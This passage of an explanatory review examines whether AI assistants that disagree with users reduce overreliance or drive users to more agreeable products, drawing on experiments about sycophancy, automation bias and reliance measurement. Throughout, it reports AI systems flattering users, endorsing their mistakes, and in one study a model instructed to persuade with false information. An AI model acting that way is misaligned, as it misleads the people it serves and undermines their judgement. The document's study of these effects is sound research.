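# Does an AI assistant that disagrees with its users reduce their overreliance, or send them to more agreeable products?

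## What reliance and churn mean, and how they can pull apart

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft documents and give advice. They also tend to agree with, validate or flatter users beyond what the evidence warrants, which researchers call *sycophancy*. An assistant that voices disagreement might help users by pointing out their mistakes and perhaps prompting them to check its answers as well. It might also annoy them, and they can download a more agreeable competitor for free. Better judgement and lost customers are separate outcomes, so a study that measures one may not establish whether the other occurs.

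### One business plan, three replies

Suppose a user plans to leave a salaried job and sell meal kits by subscription. Each box sells for $40 and costs $34 to fill and ship. Advertising costs $60 per new customer, and the average customer cancels after four boxes. The user writes that the business loses money now but will turn a profit at ten thousand customers, and asks for help with a launch announcement.

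The plan cannot work as it stands. Four boxes earn $24, so the business loses $36 on every customer, or $360,000 on ten thousand customers.

An *agreeable assistant* affirms the user's view. In this case it praises the ambition, agrees that scale will fix the margins and drafts the announcement. A *neutral assistant* takes no side. It lists margins, cancellations and advertising costs as considerations and leaves the verdict to the user. A *candid assistant* objects when it sees reason to. It says that growth will deepen the loss, shows the subtraction, and adds that a customer has to stay for ten boxes to cover the cost of advertising. *Candid disagreement* means saying plainly, with reasons, that a user's claim, plan or conduct is mistaken, as this last reply does. A *default assistant* is a commercial model as shipped, with no added instruction about agreeing or disagreeing. It may behave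 like any of the other three or somewhere in between.

The agreeable reply is milder than some in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) quotes a chatbot telling a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In those logs, 37.5% of the chatbot's messages ascribed grand significance to the user, but logs of delusional spirals are a poor guide to how often this happens to other users.

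An assistant can agree with a user without being sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, grade replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge through neutral to explicit validation, and they count agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction. If the meal kits had earned $30 a box, the agreeable reply would have been right. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define a sycophantic reply as one oriented toward pleasing the user, whether or not its facts are accurate. An assistant that praised the recipes and left out the margins would mislead the user even if everything it said was true.

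This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Developers commonly train a model toward replies that people rate highly, and if the raters favour replies that agree with the user, training can amplify that bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models, the programs that score replies during such training, on questions to which they had added a user's mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. Corrections scored higher on the rest, so training on approval does not push every answer toward agreement.

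Experimenters can also produce the styles with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. One prompt in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes the model as "direct and analytically rigorous" and instructs it to keep its position under pushback if it believes it is correct. The agreeable and candid assistants in an experiment can therefore be the same model with different system prompts.

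### Following, checking and returning

*Reliance* means acting on an assistant's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that reliance is a behaviour. It therefore differs from trust, which is an attitude. A person in a hurry, for example, may act on advice from a system they half distrust.

People also use "reliance" more loosely to mean leaving an answer unchecked or returning to the product repeatedly. These habits don't always occur together. The meal-kit user could check the sums and then follow the advice, follow it without checking, or ignore every recommendation and still return each evening for the encouragement.

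In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured separately whether people followed a chatbot's answers and whether they checked them. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and made three of the answers wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people consulted non-AI sources on all six questions, 54 on some, and 63 on none. Checking looked like a fixed personal habit, and whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to it.

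About half the participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they chose the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong, after adjustment for trust, familiarity and other traits. The evidence is moderate (p = 0.03), and warmth is at best similar to agreement, since the participants had stated no opinion for the chatbot to agree with. Still, a change of tone can affect how often people follow wrong answers without detectably changing how often they check. Visits to ordinary web pages had no measurable effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which the sources conflict.

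Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" to mean using AI more often than necessary, and distinguish it from accepting bad answers. But a company's business depends on frequent use. *Churn* means users leaving a product, whether for a competitor or altogether. Few experiments last long enough to observe it, so many measure *return intention*, a person's stated willingness to use the assistant again. This is a weaker measure, because people who say they would return may not, and people who complain about an assistant may keep using it out of habit.

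Suppose the meal-kit user reads the objection and drops the plan without redoing the subtraction. The outcome is much better, but the user has relied on the assistant exactly as before. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes a common scheme that classes abandoning a wrong answer for the machine's right one as "correct AI reliance". The user may still be just as prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. To find out, an experimenter has to include cases where the assistant's objection is wrong. If people give up sound plans as readily as unsound ones, candour has improved the advice they receive but not their judgement.

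### Counting the two kinds of error

*Overreliance* is accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong. *Underreliance* is rejecting its answer when it is right. Take a user who receives 100 answers, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 76 | 4 (underreliance) | 80 |
| **Answer is wrong** | 14 (overreliance) | 6 | 20 |
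| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The user accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 70%, and rejects 4 of the 80 right ones, an underreliance rate of 5%. The overall agreement rate, 90 answers in 100, does not reveal either rate. Someone who rejected one answer in ten at random would have the same expected agreement rate, but could expect to accept 18 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 8 of the 80 right ones.

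Published studies use different denominators to measure overreliance. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten compare the final decision with the advice, as the table does. Another ten look only at cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed. If the user already held the wrong view in 10 of the table's 14 overreliance cases and the assistant echoed it, the table would still count all 14. A measure limited to initial disagreements would exclude those 10 cases. It would count only the 4 cases where the user gave way, out of 10 initial disagreements, for a rate of 40%. The table's count is better for studying candour because the excluded cases are the sycophantic ones, including the meal-kit exchange.

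The choice of denominator can also produce very low figures. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, gives an overreliance rate of 1.7%, but this is the share of cases in which a team started out right and the AI misled it, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the 70% above. The study also shows that agreement can cause underreliance. When two AI systems offered the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When one system gave the correct answer but the other backed the team's own wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%.

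The two errors are seldom equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a community health worker who consults a chatbot. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers. If she accepts an incorrect one, she may give a patient the wrong dose. Overreliance is clearly the worse error there. The reverse could be true for someone with no supervisor to consult who dismisses a correct warning about a drug interaction.

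The table also fits real conversations poorly, because few of them end in a single answer that a person accepts or rejects. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who accepts a model's argument for one option and then chooses the other; it is unclear whether that person relied on the model. For open-ended advice, they propose judging whether the person achieved what they set out to do. This works for the meal kits, where success can eventually be checked against a bank balance, but is harder to apply to a quarrel with a sister.

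Two terms from experimental research come up often. *Effect size*, written d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, a d of about 0.77. *Preregistration* means researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so they cannot pick the most favourable analysis afterwards.

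### How many users can leave before candour backfires

Suppose a company replaces its agreeable assistant with a candid one and some users leave. Whether people overall then accept more or fewer wrong answers depends on how many users leave and what they use instead.

Let e0 be the number of wrong answers a user accepts per 100 with the present, agreeable product. In the table above it was 14. Let e1 be the number with the candid version, and e2 the number with the competitor that leavers choose. If a share s of users leaves, the average across everyone who used the original product becomes

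(1 − s) × e1 + s × e2

Candour lowers the total as long as this average is below e0. Provided that the competitor is worse than the candid version, so that e2 is larger than e1, rearranging gives the *break-even churn share*:

s < (e0 − e1) / (e2 − e1)

If overreliance averaged 12 with the original assistant, 8 with a more candid version and 15 with a competitor (all invented values), candour would lower it by 4 for each user who stayed. Each user who left for the competitor would score 7 higher than if they had stayed. The change would therefore backfire if more than 4/7 of users, or about 57%, left. The average would fall from 12 to 9.4 if a fifth of users left, but rise to 12.9 if 70% did.

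The limit can be far below 57%. A small improvement in accuracy cannot offset much churn when the alternative is bad. If candour only lowers the count from 12 to 11 and the competitor's count is 20, the limit is 1/9, so losing one user in eight is enough to cancel the benefit.

If the competitor is no worse than the present product, with e2 at 12 or below, the limit is 100% or more. Even if every user left, which would ruin the company, they would miss the improvement but accept no more wrong answers than they did at the start.

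The company's loss and the public's loss are therefore different quantities. If a company has a million subscribers paying $20 a month and a fifth of them leave, it loses $4 million a month, yet in the first example the public is still well ahead. Until 57% of users have left, the company loses money on a change that leaves people better informed, unless new customers replace those who leave. Departures alone therefore don't show that candour failed to help users.

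The count e can fall because the assistant gives fewer wrong answers or because people accept a smaller share of them. A product that gives 20 wrong answers per 100, of which users accept 60%, has an e of 12. A candid version that repeats fewer of its users' mistakes might give only 10 wrong answers, of which users accept 80%, for an e of 8. The overreliance rate has risen, but the number of errors people act on has fallen by a third. Researchers who measured only the rate would conclude that the candid version had failed.

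The formula assumes that people use both products equally often, but they may well use an agreeable competitor more. If leavers consult it one and a half times as often as they consulted the old product, each of them accepts 22.5 wrong answers in the time they used to accept 12, and the limit drops from 57% to about 28%. The formula also treats leavers and stayers as alike, which is doubtful because Yazan and colleagues found that people divide sharply into those who always check and those who never do. If the people who never check are also the ones who dislike objections, candour will drive away the users it could have helped most, and the true limit will be lower than the one calculated from averages. Users who give up assistants altogether should be counted separately, because they accept no wrong answers from a machine but still make mistakes of their own. A fuller count would also include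 the right answers that people reject, weighted by the harm each rejection does.

Of the three quantities, a company directly controls e1 but has little influence over e2. An *honesty norm*, meaning a voluntary or binding rule that assistants should not give up accuracy to win approval, would affect e2 if competitors followed it. Lowering the competitor's figure in the first example from 15 to 12 would raise the break-even share from 57% to 100%.

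## Automation-bias experiments: what makes people check a machine's advice

Psychologists studied overreliance on machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in aviation. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues gave people a simulated flight task. Some participants watched the instruments unaided, while others had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People with the computer made *omission errors*, missing events that it failed to flag even though the gauges showed the problem. They also made *commission errors*, following its wrong prompts even though their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without a computer did better on the monitoring task.

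Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. In an earlier typology, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, Parasuraman and Riley treat overreliance on a machine ("misuse") and underreliance ("disuse") as opposite failures, so a remedy for one can easily cause the other.

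An agreeable assistant makes omission errors more likely. If the meal-kit user gets a cheerful launch announcement and no mention of the margins, they may assume there is no problem. Candid disagreement would provide the missing warning, but some warnings are wrong, and a user who follows a wrong one makes a commission error. Experiments with wrong advice are therefore relevant to candour even when the machine in them never objects to anything the user has said.

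### Making people decide first, wait or ask

Many of the remedies researchers have tried slow people down or make them think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test, with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three times in four.

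Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*: they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI. The table gives the averages, with the three cognitive forcing designs pooled.

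| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Friction designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the right ingredient, all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Found it when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **"I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5)** | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Friction cut overreliance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI to mislead them. The reduction was clear only for the first step, finding the ingredient. On the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance was 30% with immediate advice and 26% with friction, a difference that could be due to chance. The three designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

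The overall averages in the table, combined with the AI's 25% error rate, give a rough estimate of underreliance. When the AI was right, people must have found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with friction, so underreliance rose from roughly 28% to 33%. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this small rise offset most of the gain from reduced overreliance.

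This experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests for the trade-off researchers often cite it for, that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The statement about frequent use is close to a measure of return intention, and the friction designs scored only 0.16 points lower on it, which could be chance. Trust was lower by a similar, equally uncertain amount. Participants did find the friction designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). People who liked and trusted the system less also did better when it was wrong, but this correlation may arise because catching a system's mistakes gives people good reason to like it less, whatever the design.

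In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that consumers "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", however much those demands improve their decisions. His opinion may be right, but Buçinca and colleagues did not observe whether users would leave, because their participants used each design for 13 questions and were paid to finish.

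Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested exercises meant to make people examine an AI's plan before judging its output. Many AI tools now write a plan before carrying out a task, and users can approve a bad plan as carelessly as a bad answer. In an experiment with 214 people, an AI produced a plan and a draft for writing tasks such as an analysis of product reviews. Before judging whether the draft was ready, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

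Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing the mental effort that people reported. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two designs based on user ratings would pick the less effective one. None of the study's four research questions covers whether people became more likely to reject sound plans, so the effect on underreliance is unknown.

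Each of these designs delays the user or prompts more thought, but the machine never objects to anything, so the user has to find the mistake. That limits how much friction can help the meal-kit user, who has already thought about the plan and believes that scale will fix it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Inviting an assistant to criticise its own answer did little for accuracy in one small study, although seeing bad reasoning ought to help people reject a wrong conclusion. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. People ended up agreeing with its first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, including "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People gave the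 same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, but they became more confident in 19 and less confident in only 8.

In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, and participants never learned which answers were correct. Theta's replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

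Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers from Theta, which reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources didn't appear to lower ratings either, as people judged replies with sources to be better justified and more useful for deciding. This is an exception to the supposed rule that whatever reduces overreliance annoys people. The result depends on the quality of the links, which in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

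People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. In the earlier sessions, for example, ChatGPT had said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted twice. These contradictions arose naturally in the model's text, so the replies containing them may have differed in other ways too. Still, a contradiction gives the reader something specific to check. A candid objection with the subtraction written out does too, although it weakens the user's case rather than the assistant's.

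### Doctors and an assistant that argues against itself

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the treatment from moment to moment, rather than applying a fixed amount of friction to trusting and suspicious users alike. They tested this on doctors and on laypeople answering science questions. Each participant worked through 30 problems. The doctors chose a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the AI was right on about 71% of problems, so neither was clearly more reliable.

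Every doctor in this experiment made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, and wrong advice still misled some of them. When they initially disagreed with the AI, doctors with high trust in it switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers measured trust rather than assigning it, so some of this difference may come from other traits of the doctors who trust the AI. Even at ordinary levels of trust, these doctors ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

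The assistant gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason call the latter *counter-explanations*. Across the doctors and laypeople, the two together reduced inappropriate reliance (overreliance and underreliance) by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each condition. Forced pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance, presumably because a pause gives a suspicious user more time but no new reason to accept the advice.

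A counter-explanation gives users reasons to doubt the assistant's own advice, whereas candid disagreement gives them reasons to doubt their own views. Counter-explanations may also be hard to use outside a laboratory. Participants reported their trust after every problem, thirty times in a sitting, which few people would do in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately predict high or low trust from behaviour instead.

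### Coaching and the skill that remains

People who make better decisions with a machine's help may not judge better without it. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and images were genuine. They detected fake news 21% more accurately with a chatbot's help, according to the university's account of the work, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons). By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study, though about a quarter of them believed they were improving.

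The chatbot's conversational style seemed to matter. Direct answers helped in the moment, but two other styles were associated with better unaided detection later. In one, the chatbot asked guiding questions instead of giving answers. In the other, called "deep probing", it made gently persuasive statements when a user was drifting toward the wrong conclusion. Deep probing is closer to candid disagreement than anything Buçinca, Kim or Ghosh tested, because the chatbot responds to the user's mistake. Both styles slowed people down at first, which Valdemar Danry, who led the research with Anku Rani, calls a trade-off "between speed and effort".

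These are associations in a small group that saw about 50 news items, so they suggest but do not prove that probing preserves skill. Accuracy without the chatbot also does not directly measure either kind of reliance error. A person could get better at spotting fakes without the chatbot and still accept whatever it said when using it.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

In ordinary use, people seldom find out quickly whether an assistant was right. They have to judge it by other signs, and they can always see whether it agrees with them.

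Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, isolated this effect. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones on which people tend to feel confident. Three versions of a model matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but each version was right on exactly 14. Nobody received feedback. Everyone then saw the same ten additional cases with the same advice.

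People who had seen more agreement relied on the model more in those last ten cases. They were more likely to switch to its answer when it differed from their initial one, with an effect size of 0.49 between the lowest and highest levels of agreement. They also thought the agreeable version was more accurate and more competent, though it was neither. The greater reliance held for both right and wrong advice, so early disagreement made people less likely to accept either the model's later mistakes or its later corrections.

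Judging by agreement is not foolish. Suppose a user is right on a share p of yes-or-no questions, and a machine is independently right on a share q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

of the questions. If the user is right 70% of the time, a machine that is right 90% of the time will agree on 66% of questions, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. The better machine agrees more often. If the user is right only half the time, both machines agree on 50%, and agreement carries no information. Below that, the worse machine agrees more.

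The rule fails when the machine's answers depend on the user's. In the speed-dating cases, the majority was right on 14 of 20. An assistant that echoed the majority would agree with it on all 20 and be right on 14, as Lu and Yin's most agreeable version was. An ideal candid assistant would correct only the majority's six mistakes, so it would be right on all 20 but agree on only 14. A user who had no feedback and ranked the two by agreement would prefer the assistant that echoed the majority.

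In Lu and Yin's least agreeable version, six of the 12 disagreements with the majority corrected a mistake and the other six introduced one. The experiment therefore shows that people penalise disagreement when its quality is mixed, but it did not test how they would treat an assistant that gave reasons and objected only when it had good ones.

In a second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Those told 80% then relied on the model more than those told 50%, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer had a detectable effect of its own. Within the 80% group, people who had met more disagreement relied on the model slightly more, perhaps because they concluded that they were the ones who had been wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. In a third experiment, disagreement on questions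 that people felt sure about reduced reliance only if the model had also mostly agreed with them on such questions.

A later test found that agreement had much less effect, with no consistent rise in reliance as agreement increased. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. On ten hard cases, an algorithm matched the participant's own prediction nine times, five times or once. Without feedback, people switched to the algorithm's answer somewhat more after five matches than after one, but nine matches brought no further increase.

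The two results can be reconciled. Fogliato and colleagues varied whether the algorithm agreed with participants on cases that participants got right only 45% of the time and felt less sure about. By the formula above, agreement on such cases is almost no evidence of a machine's accuracy, so participants had little reason to judge the algorithm by it. They also knew from the start that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning events it rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. An objection is therefore most likely to damage an assistant's credibility when, as with the meal-kit user, it contradicts something the user feels sure about and the user knows nothing about the assistant's record.

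Agreement did have a clear effect on confidence in this experiment. Without feedback, people became more confident in their own predictive ability when the algorithm had matched their predictions more often. Moving from low to medium agreement raised their confidence by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. An agreeable assistant may therefore make people surer of mistakes they have already made, a harm that a measure of reliance would miss.

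### When the machine argues back

The models in these tests of agreement gave only a prediction or a probability, whereas a chatbot can argue. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to defend an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, the model agreed with every student twice and disagreed twice, but how often it was right varied between students. In the fifth, it always disagreed.

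When students felt unsure about the last question, they usually gave way to the model's objection. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 76% gave way when the objection was right and 82% when it was wrong. The difference could be chance, and students were no more accurate after the last conversation than before it. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and about nine in ten gave way whether the model had been right in all four earlier conversations or in none.

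A third experiment, with 420 students, made the test harder by ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence and having the model argue for a wrong answer. Without feedback, 48% of students gave up their correct answer when the model had been wrong every time before, and 38% did when it had been right every time, a difference that could be chance. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. Feedback made students less likely to follow a bad adviser, but more likely to follow a good one when it made its first mistake. Users who had come to trust a candid assistant would face the same risk whenever one of its objections was wrong.

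The arguments accounted for much of the persuasion. A one-line message naming the wrong answer, with no reasons, persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for a conversation. This may explain why students gave way so readily to a machine that disagreed with them, while Lu and Yin's participants thought less of theirs for disagreeing. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, so an assistant can dispute an answer and still be sycophantic toward the person who gave it. A candid assistant would not invent facts, so honest objections would probably persuade fewer people. Still, the results show that people who change their minds after an objection have not necessarily checked it.

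Jones and colleagues also asked students in the first experiment what they thought of the adviser. Every version had disagreed with them equally often, but students found the one that was always wrong less likeable than the one that was always right. They also said they would be less likely to follow its advice in a real situation (2.5 out of 7, against 4.1). In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the corresponding ratings were 3.9 and 4.5, too close to tell apart.

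## Debugging, writing and policy debate with an assistant told to disagree

Outside reasoning exercises like those of Jones and colleagues, people usually encounter an assistant's objections while trying to get something done. Three research groups have compared more and less agreeable assistants in such settings, with students fixing code and other people revising emails or discussing politics. Disagreement clearly improved the finished work only in the coding task. The clear drops in ratings all came from conversations about policy and politics.

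### Novices and a chatbot that knew their mistakes

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student debugged two short programs, one to predict who earns a high income and one to predict which wines are good. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help. They used an agreeable ("high sycophancy") chatbot for one program and a candid ("low sycophancy") chatbot for the other.

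Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another model that had the solutions read the student's message and listed the mistaken beliefs behind it. The researchers told the agreeable chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs and never correct them. They gave the candid chatbot the same list but no instruction about disagreeing, and it corrected most mistakes.

The researchers tested each repaired program on fresh data and scored it so that 0% matched the original program's performance and 100% matched a version with every error fixed. Students averaged 49% with the candid chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, though the 5% could be due to chance. Individual results varied widely, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap itself is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

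Students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from −100 (surely false) to 100 (surely true). The candid chatbot weakened their misconceptions, moving their ratings toward the truth on statements they had initially got wrong. The agreeable chatbot had no detectable effect on those ratings. But the number of statements students got right did not rise detectably more with the candid chatbot than with the agreeable one. Neither chatbot detectably changed students' confidence in what they already had right.

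Students followed the two chatbots' advice about equally often and brought them similar shares of mistaken ideas, but 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot ended in overreliance, compared with 3% with the candid one. These percentages are shares of all interactions, including those in which the chatbot was right, so they fall when a chatbot gives less bad advice. That probably explains most of the difference, since students got better advice from the candid chatbot and were just as ready to follow it.

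The experiment could not show whether the students would also have followed bad objections, because the candid chatbot's corrections came indirectly from an answer key, which no real assistant has. The researchers also encouraged students to start with their own theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot more mistakes to endorse than it might get in ordinary use.

Students' ratings of the candid and agreeable chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ detectably, and students felt more engaged with the candid one. Half of them noticed no difference between the chatbots, five noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of explanation, and only seven described a difference in how readily the chatbots agreed. One student who did worse with the agreeable chatbot blamed this on having asked it uninformed questions, and users who blame themselves for an assistant's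 flattery have no reason to stop using it.

Twenty-four people are too few to establish that candour doesn't reduce users' goodwill. Bo and colleagues chose that number to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They also didn't ask students which chatbot they would use again.

A correct objection can lower a user's rating of an assistant. One student, P23, told the candid chatbot that the income program could not be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere) because it used only six features. The chatbot correctly replied that it was overfitting. P23 ignored the correction, left out the suggested fixes, and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had named a problem that P23 still didn't believe in. This is underreliance, and P23 was judging the chatbot by whether it agreed,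 as Lu and Yin's participants did. Yet P23 also said in the interview that the candid chatbot "focuses more on the truth and reality", so a user can apparently recognise an assistant's candour in general and still mark it down for a particular correction.

### Four personas, two hundred policy debaters and two hundred email writers

A much larger study did find a penalty in ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini different personas. They instructed the "objective" persona, a candid assistant, to push back on mistakes and to keep its position unless the user offered a new reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona affirmed the user first and raised any concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona was instructed never to say the user was wrong. The "baseline" was the default assistant.

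Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human participants. A simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a set that tends to elicit common falsehoods from models. In the policy study, 200 people then each discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one persona. In the email study, 198 others drafted two emails, revised them with a persona's feedback, and submitted final versions for grading.

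| | Candid | Default | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model's accuracy under pressure** | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| **Model's accuracy on neutral questions** | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| **Respect, compared with default (5-point scale)** | −0.78 | – | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| **Satisfaction, compared with default (5-point scale)** | −0.64 | – | −0.17 | −0.12 |
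| **Policy discussions that changed an opinion** | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| **Policy discussions that lowered confidence** | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| **Average gain in email quality (0 to 5)** | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The accuracy figures are for the model, since the participants never took these tests. The prompts changed how readily the model switched away from a correct answer, but not its underlying knowledge, because all four personas did about equally well on neutral questions.

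People in the policy study rated the candid persona lower for respect and satisfaction than any of the other three. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly agreeable persona. It also scored lower than the default for trust, at 3.73 against 4.26. The agreeable personas did no better than the default on any of these measures and scored slightly lower for satisfaction.

A company that made its default assistant more agreeable would therefore lower the assistant's accuracy under pressure from about 60% to 45% or even 9%, without making users more satisfied. Making it more candid would raise accuracy by 22 points but lower satisfaction by more than half a point. One likely reason satisfaction would fall with candor but not rise with agreeableness is that the default was already agreeable. On three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral, it sided with the user's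 stated view 72 to 80% of the time. Its average satisfaction score was also 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for flattery to raise it.

People's behavior afterwards changed much less than their ratings did. They altered their stated opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between personas. Confidence fell more often after discussions with the candid persona than with the default, but the evidence that personas differed on this measure was borderline after Naveed and Fain corrected for testing multiple outcomes (p = 0.056). Because these policy questions have no answer key, it is impossible to tell whether a drop in confidence was justified or to count either kind of reliance error.

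By contrast, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people's views shifted more after talking to a chatbot that opposed them than after talking to either of two other kinds. The opposing chatbot was designed to take the other side, whereas Naveed and Fain's candid persona was free to agree, which may explain why the opposing chatbot moved people more.

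The emails were a better test of whether candour improves the result, because a grader could score them. Participants wrote to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Those with the candid persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the mildly agreeable persona, though only the difference between the candid and mildly agreeable personas was clearly more than chance. The extra revision made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails, as graded by another AI model.

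This null result is weaker evidence than it appears. Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their written English as advanced, and advanced writers have little opportunity to make mistakes in a complaint about headphones. All four personas also shared instructions that let them identify problems in the draft but not rewrite it. Those instructions may have made even the strongly agreeable persona a passable editor. The debugging students, by contrast, held definite wrong theories that an assistant could correct or endorse.

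The ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust come only from the policy discussions, so they don't show how people feel about candid criticism of their writing. Naveed and Fain also didn't measure whether people intended to return to the assistant. People exchanged about as many messages with the candid persona as with the others, but they were paid to hold a conversation of roughly a set length.

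### Political conversations and the charge of bias

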